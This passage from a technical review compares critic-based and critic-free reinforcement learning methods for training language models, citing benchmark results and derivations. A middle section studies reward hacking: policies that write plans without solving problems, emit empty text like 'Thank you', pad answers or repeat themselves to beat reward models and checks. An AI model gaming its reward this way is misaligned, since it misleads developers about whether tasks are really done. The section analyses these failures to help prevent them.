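|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic step per policy step | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of past rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The evidence is clearest for the second critic step, which improved both test scores and raised the critic's explained variance after about 400 steps. Freezing the attention layers made the critic's gradients smaller and smoother, but its effect on the policy is less certain because it raised one test score by 6.7 points and the other by only 0.3.

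VAPO's training collapsed after about 90 steps, probably more because of outdated data than because of its critic. PPO-style clipping affected almost none of its tokens, so training continued on tokens that the current policy had become much more or less likely to generate. GRPO also collapsed with its usual clipping, after about 160 steps, but was stable with SAO's clipping rule.

### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai used SAO to help train its open model GLM-5.2. Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026) presents it as a model for long tasks, with a context of a million tokens. Z.ai trains its models with slime, its own asynchronous software. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line, compared with 62.0 for its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

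The use of SAO shows that a developer considered a critic worth the memory even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but not how much the critic helped. Z.ai doesn't mention a critic in its account, and Hou and colleagues don't compare results for GLM-5.2 with and without one.

### One advantage per turn

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole turn as one action. Its critic predicts a value at the end of each tool output, just before the agent responds. A turn's TD residual is the prediction before the next turn minus the prediction before the current one. In the example, the predictions are 0.5 before the command and 0.3 before the repair, so the residuals are −0.2 for the command and +0.7 for the repair. Each residual is the sum of that turn's token residuals under SAO's rule, but every token in a turn now gets the same advantage.

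PPO's probability ratio also applies to the whole turn, as the product of the ratios of the turn's tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the product is about 7.3, far outside the usual clipping interval. The paper therefore suggests using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead.

Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic is harder to train than a turn-level one because the history usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole block of tool output. This could matter if the critic learns from its own later predictions, but at $\lambda = 1$ the target for every prefix is the final reward, no matter how the history grows. Li and colleagues report better results with turn-level PPO than with token-level PPO on the simulated shop WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, using models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

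Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found that token-level SAO outperformed two step-level versions. After 400 training steps, it scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while the step-level versions scored 87.3% and 85.8%. The step-level versions were also 4.0 and 6.3 points behind on BeyondAIME. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the more detailed training signal that separate tokens provide.

But their step-level critics differ from Turn-PPO's. One takes the value of a step from its last token, and the other averages the predictions over all its tokens, so both values seem to depend on what the agent wrote in that step. This would break the condition in the baseline proof. Suppose a bad command lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0.1. Turn-PPO would give the command an advantage of about −0.4. A baseline taken from the end of the command would already be 0.1, so the advantage would be close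 to zero. The experiment is therefore evidence against these two designs, but not against turn-level advantages in general. The tasks also differ. A turn in a mathematics problem can contain a long chain of reasoning, where separate credit for each token matters more than in a short shopping command.

### Starting without a pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic and the process that produced it are not public, so Bai and colleagues reproduced the method without value pretraining. They copied the critic from the policy and warmed it up for ten steps. When policy training began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single-turn mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool, meaning that the variance of its errors was about four to six times that of the rewards it was predicting. The critic did not match a constant prediction until about step 30 or 36.

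Averaged over three years of AIME, this version trailed GRPO on single-turn problems by 9.9 points at step 100 and by 1.7 points at step 500. With the tool, it trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 points at the end. The researchers suggest that a critic is more useful with tools because it can separate the contributions of different turns.

Li²SAO starts with groups of rollouts and later switches to single rollouts. At first, the policy generates eight answers per problem and trains on group-relative advantages. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each answer's reward minus the group average, so it cannot succeed just by identifying easy problems. Its loss ignores tokens before the point where successful and failed answers diverge, and includes a term that encourages it to rank successes above failures. Training switches permanently to one rollout per problem and ordinary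 GAE once the critic passes two accuracy tests for ten steps in a row, or at step 150 if that hasn't happened by then.

| Method | Single-turn AIME average at step 500 (%) | AIME average with Python at step 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| SAO without value pretraining | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 67.0 | 64.6 |

The critic cannot explain all of Li²SAO's lead over GRPO. On single-turn problems, Li²SAO was already 7.4 points ahead at step 100, but the critic did not influence the policy until the switch at step 142. Before the switch, both methods used the same kind of advantage, but only Li²SAO had SAO's clipping rule. The early lead could be due to that rule or to chance.

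A critic can also easily pass the tests for switching without being able to judge unfinished work, because they check its prediction at the last token, when the final answer is usually visible. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests does not guarantee accurate values. After the switch, the critic also has to learn how hard each problem is, because this information was removed from its earlier targets.

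On SWE-bench Verified, with a 30-billion-parameter model, Li²SAO solved 27.2% of the tasks, compared with 25.8% for GSPO, the best group-based method, and 24.6% for GRPO. With a version of the model specialised in programming, its lead over GSPO was only 0.6 points, or three tasks. Starting with groups seems to be a workable substitute for value pretraining, but Li²SAO was not compared with SAO's own pretrained critic. This approach also does not help where only one attempt is possible, because the first part of training needs groups.

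### Single rollouts without a critic

Groups are not the only alternative to a critic. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a method from NVIDIA, use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. With 128 tasks and one rollout for each, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} R_j.$$

This baseline ignores how hard each task is. If the policy solves half of the batch, a success on a task that it solves 90% of the time gets an advantage of +0.5, while an accurate critic would give the first token of that attempt only +0.1 at $\lambda = 1$. The extra credit averages out, so it adds noise but hardly any bias. In return, the batch covers four times as many tasks as one with groups of four.

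Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives failed rollouts too much weight if they are longer than successful ones. Suppose half the rollouts succeed with 1,000 tokens each and half fail with 2,000. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but the average over all tokens is −0.17 because the failures contain twice as many. FlashREINFORCE averages within each rollout first, so long and short rollouts count equally. When the researchers switched a stable run to averaging over all tokens, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 19% to 45% within about 150 updates.

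Ruan and colleagues correct the same imbalance in SPO++, which uses a stored success rate for each task as its baseline. They still average over all tokens, but subtract the token-weighted average from the advantages. In the example, the successes then get +0.67 and the failures −0.33 (before rescaling), which balance when weighted by length. SPO++ also weights each past result by the age of the policy version that produced it, so a slow attempt does not count as recent just because it arrived late.

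FlashREINFORCE discards a whole outdated rollout, whereas SAO discards individual tokens. FlashREINFORCE measures how much the probabilities of a rollout's tokens have changed since the policy generated them, and discards the rollout if the average change is too large. It does this because ignoring a single outdated token does not remove it from the text that later tokens follow. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training collapsed after about 1,200 updates when individual tokens were discarded, but remained stable for 2,160 when whole rollouts were discarded. SAO's longest reported runs lasted about 1,000 steps, but it uses a different measure and a much wider limit, so the test does not show that SAO would collapse too.

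### How the evidence compares

The best-controlled experiment in *FlashREINFORCE* compared 128 problems with one answer each against 32 problems with four answers each, using the same loss and the same rule for outdated rollouts. Over 30 evaluations on AIME, training with single answers averaged 0.43 points higher, less than the usual change between one evaluation and the next. Giving up groups therefore neither reduced nor improved accuracy.

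FlashREINFORCE's larger leads over GRPO are less informative. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on three tests, compared with 60.3% for GRPO, but GRPO used its ordinary loss and clipping. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, FlashREINFORCE succeeded in 96.5% of unfamiliar games, compared with 76.8% for GRPO, but the GRPO result came from another group's experiments.

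Ruan and colleagues repeated their experiments three to five times, so their results are more reliable than those from single runs. SPO++ raised the average reward during training from 0.53 to 0.72 on ALFWorld with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.22 to 0.24 on mathematics with Python. They compared it only with its predecessor, SPO, and not with GRPO or a critic, so the improvement over SPO doesn't show that a stored success rate can replace a critic.

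SAO's case against critic-free single rollouts rests mainly on the last row of its ablation table, where replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem lowered the AIME 2025 score by 17.5 points. Some of those rewards may have come from a much weaker policy. This baseline also scored far below GRPO with SAO's clipping, whereas FlashREINFORCE's batch average matched its group baseline, so it was probably a poor representative of critic-free methods. Hou and colleagues also simulated a user whose preferred writing style changed during training. The critic adapted faster than an average of the last 128 rewards, but an average over the current batch would contain few or no rewards from before the change.

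Neither paper compares SAO with FlashREINFORCE directly. SAO gained about four points over groups with matching rules for outdated data, while FlashREINFORCE gained roughly none, which is some evidence that a critic adds accuracy. But SAO's experiment used a 30-billion-parameter model with tools and up to 128,000 tokens, while FlashREINFORCE's used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no tools and answers of at most 8,192 tokens. Bai and colleagues also found a critic less useful on single-turn problems. Hu and colleagues accept that a learned critic can assign credit more precisely across turns, and present their method as needing fewer resources, not as the most accurate.

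## Can a critic's errors lead to reward hacking?

A critic is a learned model, so the policy might come to write text that the critic overrates instead of text that earns more reward. The argument that this causes reward hacking has four premises:

1. The critic overfits, and its predictions contain systematic errors.
2. The errors change the credit that tokens receive.
3. The policy exploits an error before observed rewards correct the critic.
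4. The result is reward hacking: the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

Critics make systematic errors, and these can push the policy in the wrong direction when $\lambda$ is below 1. The claim that this leads to reward hacking is less well supported, because text that only the critic overrates does not raise the measured reward. The best-documented cases of reward hacking come from faults in the reward itself, and several occurred in training without a critic.

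### What overfitting means for a critic

"Overfitting" here can mean that the critic memorises the answers it trains on, that it fits targets consisting mostly of its own predictions, or that it helps the policy to overfit.

Memorisation does the most damage if the program updates the critic before it computes the advantages. Schulman and colleagues point out that every TD residual could be zero in that case. The policy would then stop learning at any $\lambda$, but it would not be exploiting the critic's errors.

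Schulman and colleagues also limited how far the critic could move on a single batch. With $N$ states in the batch, they required

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\left(V_\phi(s_n) - V_{\text{old}}(s_n)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the old critic's mean squared error on that batch. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the predictions can change by about 0.07 on average (as a root mean square), however closely a larger change would fit the data. Value clipping in PPO has a similar purpose but limits each prediction separately.

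Memorised answers can still affect later batches. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, but the critic has memorised one success and predicts 1 for the prompt. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token of the next answer gets an advantage of 0 if the answer succeeds and −1 if it fails, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. The average squared advantage doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, which makes the update noisier but not biased, because the critic makes its prediction before the policy samples the token.

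A critic can also learn a false rule from a few answers. If 40% of answers succeed and a phrase has no effect on success, three answers that contain it will still all succeed 6.4% of the time. Answers contain thousands of different phrases, so some phrases will by chance seem to predict success. A critic trained for many gradient steps on the same batch may learn to overrate these phrases.

Fitting bootstrapped targets is a different problem from overfitting to observed rewards. In the BPCO experiments, the critic matched its bootstrapped targets almost perfectly, but those targets contained too little of the observed rewards.

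The BPCO experiments also show how a critic can speed up overfitting by the policy. In their small test, Qi and colleagues trained on 1,460 problems for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 answers, or about 1,050 answers per problem. They measured generalisation by accuracy on AIME 2025, which rose faster when the critic could see the reference answer but peaked earlier and then declined. In a separate comparison without the reference answer, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. Training with $\lambda = 1$ avoided the decline but was slower. The length-adaptive setting with $\alpha = 0.4$ learned faster than $\lambda = 1$ and overfitted less than a fixed 0.99.

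These results are poor evidence that the policy was exploiting the critic. The training reward came from an automatic check and improved fastest in the runs that overfitted, so the policy was getting better at the training problems themselves. The critic with the reference answer also had a higher explained variance, so overfitting came sooner with a better critic. Bias from the critic may have contributed to the decline at $\lambda = 0.99$, but the experiment does not separate it from the effect of faster fitting. With 40,300 problems, giving the critic the reference answer improved AIME accuracy as well as the training reward, so more problems or earlier stopping may be enough to prevent the decline.

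### How an error reaches the policy

Suppose a partial answer has a 40% chance of success and the critic correctly predicts 0.4. The policy then writes a confident phrase, such as "this is easy to verify". The phrase does not change the chance of success, but the critic's prediction rises to 0.7 and stays there until the answer ends $k$ tokens later.

If the phrase counts as a single token, its own TD residual is +0.3. The residuals after it are zero until the last token, whose residual averages 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. This correction reaches the phrase with a weight of $\lambda^k$, so the phrase's expected advantage is

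$$0.3 + \lambda^k (0.4 - 0.7) = 0.3\,(1 - \lambda^k).$$

The true advantage is zero. The table shows the estimate at several settings. The length-adaptive estimates are calculated with the phrase at the start of the answer.

| Setting | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
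| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the error cancels completely. At lower settings, the empty phrase can get more credit than useful work. With an accurate critic, a step that raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5 would get a credit of 0.1, a third of what the phrase gets at $\lambda = 0.95$ in a long answer. The length-adaptive settings keep the error from growing with the length of the answer, but do not remove it.

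The policy can even learn a harmful phrase this way. If the phrase lowers the chance of success to 0.3, its true advantage is −0.1, but its expected estimate is $0.3 - 0.4\lambda^k$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the expected estimate is positive whenever the answer continues for at least six more tokens.

The same error also makes the policy less likely to end its answer. If the critic's prediction stays 0.3 too high, a token that ends the answer has an average advantage of −0.3. A token with 100 more tokens to follow gets only about −0.002 at $\lambda = 0.95$, even if both choices lead to success equally often. A phrase that the critic overrates can therefore lead to padding as well as more uses of the phrase.

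Restricting the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, as BPCO does, limits these effects. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a starting value of 0.4, the phrase could get a credit of at most 0.6. An unrestricted critic might predict 3, giving the phrase a credit of up to 2.6, more than any correct step could earn.

### Whether observed rewards correct the critic in time

If a critic keeps training on observed rewards, its prediction of 0.7 after the phrase is pulled down, because the rewards there average only 0.4. This correction speeds up as the phrase spreads. In a batch of 512 answers, a phrase used in 1% of answers provides about five examples, but if the policy comes to use it in half its answers, the critic trains on 256 examples per batch.

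How much the policy learns before the critic corrects its error depends on how fast each network changes. If the critic removes a tenth of its remaining error with every batch, the phrase's undeserved credit falls from 0.30 to 0.27, then to 0.243. With a low $\lambda$ and a long answer, the credit adds up to 0.3/0.1 = 3 over training, as much as ten batches at the original error would give. If the critic removes only a hundredth per batch, the total is equivalent to 100 batches. Hou and colleagues' practice of taking two critic steps for every policy step should therefore reduce exploitation as well as noise.

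Bootstrapped targets slow the correction down. In the example, if 100 tokens follow the phrase and the critic's target also uses $\lambda = 0.95$, the average target right after the phrase is

$$0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.698.$$

The critic's prediction of 0.7 seems almost perfect by this standard. Until the correction spreads back from the end of the answer, the policy keeps receiving nearly the full undeserved credit. Training the critic on observed rewards, as VC-PPO does, removes this delay.

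Correcting the critic does not necessarily undo what the policy has learned. Once the critic predicts 0.4 after the phrase, a harmless phrase has an expected advantage of zero, so the reward does not push the policy to use it less. A KL penalty would gradually make the phrase rarer if the reference model seldom used it. If the phrase reduces the chance of success, an accurate critic gives it a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

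Yuan and colleagues traced a collapse in answer length to a badly initialised critic, which shows that a policy can follow a critic's error for a long time. This case supports the second and third premises, but the policy's accuracy fell from the start of training, so it was not reward hacking.

### The risks of a frozen critic

Training does not correct the errors of a frozen critic. In DVPO, the advantages also contain no observed reward, so a phrase that the frozen value model overrates would keep receiving too much credit throughout training.

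*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the revised DVPO paper, presents freezing the value model mainly as a source of stability, because the policy no longer has to learn from a changing critic. But it acknowledges that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot during training, and that the value model may inherit biases from the preference data. It suggests updating the value model from time to time with newly collected preferences. Each update would also give the developer a chance to correct errors that the policy had begun to exploit.

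The reported results show no sign of severe exploitation. Starting from Llama 3 8B-Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.3 for PPO and 34.1 for GRPO. Starting from Mistral 7B-Instruct, DVPO scored 24.7, compared with 19.4 for PPO and 21.8 for GRPO. Reducing the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.01, which could make exploitation easier, lowered DVPO's Arena-Hard score by only 1.7 points. On the other two benchmarks, the smaller coefficient raised one score and slightly lowered the other.

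Huang and colleagues also tested the frozen value model on prompts from a different dataset. The version based on Llama 3 8B identified the better of two answers 68.1% of the time on familiar data and 63.3% on the new data. PPO's critic, tested after training, was less accurate on both, at 60.6% and 57.5%, although it had learned to predict the rewards of its own policy, not to compare answers from other models.

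These tests used only 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which gives the policy little time to find subtle errors in the value model. The benchmarks also use language models as judges. These judges would probably penalise nonsense, but they could miss a fault they share with the value model, such as a preference for a confident tone.

### Exploiting the critic and exploiting the reward

Exploiting an error counts as reward hacking if the error is in the reward itself, rather than only in the critic. If only the critic overrates a phrase, answers that contain it don't get a higher reward, so the measured reward stalls, or falls if the phrase displaces useful work. If the reward is faulty, the measured reward rises while quality declines, and an accurate critic learns to predict the faulty reward. The table shows how to tell these two problems apart and how both differ from overfitting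 by the policy.

| Problem | Critic's predictions | Measured reward in training | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy follows an error in the critic | Differ systematically from the observed rewards | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
| The policy exploits a fault in the reward | Can match the observed rewards | Rises | Eventually falls |
| The policy overfits the training problems | Can match the observed rewards | Rises | Falls on new problems |

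The comparison in the second column has to use observed rewards, not bootstrapped targets. High explained variance does not rule out reward hacking. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, a critic that has learned this will predict the scores better.

This distinction does not apply when a frozen value model replaces the reward, as in DVPO. The model's predictions are then the only signal the policy is trained to increase, so a policy that exploits errors in them is hacking its reward in the usual sense.

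### Reward hacking without a critic

The standard experiment on faulty reward models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Hacking is difficult to measure because human judgements are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They then trained the policy against a second, proxy reward model and tracked both scores as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased.

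The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the early gain required about four times the divergence. It later declined while the policy was still optimising the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 follow-up, calls this later phase, in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward, overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This method has no critic and does not update the policy, so overoptimisation does not require a critic. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise, but the relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026),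 researchers have since found a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Larger policies started with better gold scores and gained less from training, but they overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. At a given divergence, the KL penalty increased the policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. This suggests that the penalty limits overoptimisation mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as stopping earlier would.

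This research is from 2022 and concerns reward models that score whole answers. *Stop Summation* (2025) studied a process reward model, which scores every reasoning step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained it on human labels of whether each step was correct, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Their main experiments used RLOO, which has no critic, so the policy had no critic errors to exploit.

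Step scores are usually added up. In an invented example that shows the danger of this, an answer has two planning steps scoring 0.5 each, a wrong calculation scoring −0.6 and a final step scoring −0.1. A step's return is the credit it receives before the program subtracts a baseline.

| Step | Score | Return by summing later scores | Return by taking the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
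| Second planning step | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Final step | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the answer a positive total even though its calculation is wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a few high-scoring steps can compensate for incorrect ones. The policy can also raise its score by planning endlessly. At 0.5 per step, ten planning steps with no solution would score 5, while a correct four-step solution would score 2.

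Cheng and colleagues saw this behaviour when they trained with summed scores. Training collapsed at step 25, and the policy learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return of step $t$ is

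$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Adding more planning steps now earns nothing, because the return can never exceed the lowest score. To avoid changing the rest of the training program, PURE multiplies each step's score by a weight and then sums as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

Lower scores get larger weights. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the wrong calculation in the example gets more than 99% of the total weight.

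With the minimum of the step scores, training remained stable for over 200 training steps, and the best version reached an average of 49.3. But at about training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write irrelevant text such as "Thank you", or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it could score such a step highly even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to add empty steps, but the policy can still score well without solving the problem.

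Checking the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems largely prevented this by removing the incentive to give empty answers. It also raised the average score to 53.3. The process reward model still provided most of the training signal.

If a critic overrates planning, its prediction can rise over the first few planning steps but then has to level off. GAE gives credit only for changes in the prediction, so further planning steps then earn no extra credit. At $\lambda = 1$, the last token's residual also cancels any rise that the reward does not justify. When process rewards are summed, a reward model that overrates planning adds reward for every additional planning step, and no later term cancels it. A faulty process reward is therefore easier to exploit than an equally faulty critic, unless a low $\lambda$ prevents the cancellation.

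Cheng and colleagues also ran PURE with GAE, GRPO and REINFORCE++, using both process scores and checked answers. All the methods performed similarly for the first 150 steps. GAE learned slightly more slowly but was a little steadier over the last 50 steps. Its critic made the forward and backward passes take about 30% longer. This comparison is weak evidence on whether a critic encourages hacking, because the combined reward had already made hacking much less likely.

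Training can fail even with an automatic check. In a run with doubled process rewards, long, repetitive answers began to pass the check at step 361, and training collapsed within five gradient steps. When the researchers gave such answers a reward of 0, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition test missed. Training a critic on these rewards would have pushed it towards assigning high values to the repetition too.

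### Can a good critic dampen the noise in a reward?

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) argue in *VRPO* that a strong critic can also protect the policy from unreliable rewards and provide better advantages than the reward model alone.

This is plausible for random errors. Suppose an automatic check gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, chosen at random. A prefix with a true success rate of $p$ then has an expected reward of

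$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

Every true advantage shrinks to 60% of its size but keeps its sign, so the errors weaken the signal without reversing it. A critic can average out these errors over many answers. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the policy benefits from this averaging because its advantages depend less on the verdict for any one answer.

A systematic fault in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, carries over into the critic's training target, so a critic that fits this target perfectly passes the fault on to the policy. At $\lambda = 1$, no critic can remove the fault's effect, because the critic's predictions are only a baseline and don't change the expected gradient. A critic can weaken the effect only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic fails to learn the fault, in which case the bias from bootstrapping happens to help.

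VRPO tries to make the critic rely on the meaning of the text instead of incidental features that happen to correlate with the reward. Before predicting a value, the critic compresses its hidden state into a noisy vector $z$, and a penalty limits how much information $z$ contains (an information bottleneck). The critic also keeps a frozen language-model output layer. At the positions where the critic is most uncertain, two additional losses train it to predict the actual tokens and to be more certain about them.

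Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to hold service dialogues on topics such as insurance and food orders. The reward came from a model trained on 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o then graded the policy against fixed criteria, and the table gives the average of three measures.

| Training step | PPO | GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| 50 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 | 48.1 | 88.1 |
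| 150 | 52.4 | 39.1 | 85.3 |
| 200 | 48.1 | 36.3 | 83.8 |
| Last | 40.1 | 36.2 | 83.8 |

With PPO and GRPO, responses grew much longer as quality collapsed, while VRPO's responses stayed about the same length. Zhu and colleagues conclude that PPO and GRPO exploited the reward model's preference for length. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed before PPO, which has an ordinary one, so an ordinary critic neither caused the reward hacking nor prevented it.

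The comparison does not show why the collapse came later with PPO. The critic may have dampened the faulty reward, or PPO may have changed the policy more slowly. The same question arises for VRPO, whose average also fell by about four points after step 100. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues did, would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Early stopping would have worked well here, since PPO at step 50 scored as high as VRPO ever did.

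Some evidence suggests that the critic is a good place to intervene. When Zhu and colleagues applied their method to the reward model instead and trained with PPO, they got a final score of 47.7, better than ordinary PPO but far below VRPO. In a separate test on mathematics, adding the two language losses to the critic gave an average of 42.4%, compared with 37.9% for adding them to the policy. These results make it less likely that VRPO's gains come only from the extra training signal.

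Zhu and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems without reliable reference answers. They sampled five answers per problem and treated the most common one as correct if at least three agreed. The errors in these labels are probably not random, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | VRPO |
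|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.8 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 36.6 | 38.1 |

VRPO had the highest average each time, but having an ordinary critic made no consistent difference. PPO did much better than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, about the same on Qwen3-1.7B and slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. GRPO also scored about a point higher than PPO on four mathematics tests with Llama 3.1 8B. Dr. GRPO also has no critic, but it didn't collapse on Qwen2.5-7B as GRPO did, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a more likely cause of the collapse than its lack of a critic.

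## When a critic is worth having: comparisons with critic-free training

Developers first gave up critics for practical reasons. Lambert names two expected benefits of GRPO, the method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It avoids keeping another set of trained weights in memory, and developers do not have to teach a language model to predict values, a task for which researchers had not established good practices. The task is hard because the reward for the finished answer is the only evidence about the value of its prefixes, and an answer may have thousands of them. DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after R1's success.

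These are reasons to avoid using a critic, but they do not show that training works as well without one. That would require an argument that language models do not need the noise reduction a critic provides.

### Why noise may matter less when training starts from a strong model

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make this argument for training from human feedback in *Back to Basics*. Earlier studies had found policy gradients without a critic too noisy for text, but they started from random or weak models. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model gives most of the probability at each position to a few tokens, so large, erratic updates are much less likely.

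A simple calculation supports this. The gradient of a sampled token's log probability with respect to the model's logits has an average squared length of

$$1 - \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^2.$$

Each token's contribution is close to 1 if the policy chooses evenly among many tokens, but only about 0.02 if it gives one token a probability of 0.99. These contributions add up over an answer. At 0.02 per token, the total is 1 for a 50-token summary and 200 for a 10,000-token chain of thought. The argument is therefore stronger for short answers than for long ones.

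Ahmadian and colleagues used PPO to train models based on Llama 7B at four values of $\lambda$, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each step down to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, since clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average.

The $\lambda$ experiment is evidence against bootstrapping but not against critics, because PPO at $\lambda = 1$ still subtracts the critic's prediction as a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried RLOO and the simpler REINFORCE, which have no critic and treat the whole answer as one action. REINFORCE uses the average of all past rewards as its baseline.

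"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) reports that "Vanilla Policy Gradient REINFORCE" beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and base model. That name combines two methods the paper treats separately elsewhere, and one of them, vanilla policy gradient, has a learned baseline. Some of the margin may come from dropping bootstrapping rather than the critic. RLOO, which has no critic, also beat PPO on every dataset and model.

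The results for RLOO are relevant to GRPO too. Lambert shows that the advantages in Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{RLOO}}_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\hat{A}^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}_i.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, Dr. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and RLOO gives it 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. RLOO's advantages are larger by the same factor, 8/7, for every answer in the group, so with groups of equal size the difference has the same effect as a slightly higher learning rate.

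### Results that favoured PPO

Shan and colleagues reply that the popularity of critic-free methods does not prove critics unnecessary. They argue that giving every token the same credit may limit how good a policy can become, especially in long tasks. They found that the average reward of eight answers was a poor prediction of the value of each prefix. In their training runs on mathematics, methods with a critic reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than critic-free ones, although standard critics ended only about one point ahead of GRPO.

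Other groups reported larger leads, such as VAPO's ten points over DAPO and SAO's four points over GRPO on AIME. Wei and colleagues object that such comparisons usually cover a single batch size and few kinds of task, so they do not show whether the lead would hold in other settings.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, went back to the kind of task for which researchers developed PPO. They trained small networks on five control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a simulated humanoid walk, with ten runs per method. PPO with a critic did much better than every critic-free version on all the tasks except CartPole. The critic-free versions, including GRPO, performed about the same as each other, whether the baseline was the batch average, a moving average or even a random number. In CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score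 and then got worse, which the researchers attribute to too many updates and little tuning.

This is weaker evidence for a critic than it seems, because the methods differed in more than the baseline. PPO used $\lambda = 0.95$ and a discount of 0.99, and updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments. The critic-free versions used no discount and updated only after complete episodes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose episodes last 1,000 steps, the budget of a million steps therefore gave PPO about 980 batches to update on and GRPO only 125. GRPO also made progress in HalfCheetah with a discount of 0.9, after failing without one.

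The groups were also a poor substitute for answers to a shared prompt. They combined episodes with different starting states, so a high reward could simply mean an easier start. This may explain why groups of eight generally did better than larger ones. De Oliveira and colleagues also point out that language models start with strong policies and usually get a single reward at the end, conditions that favour critic-free training.

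### A comparison across batch sizes

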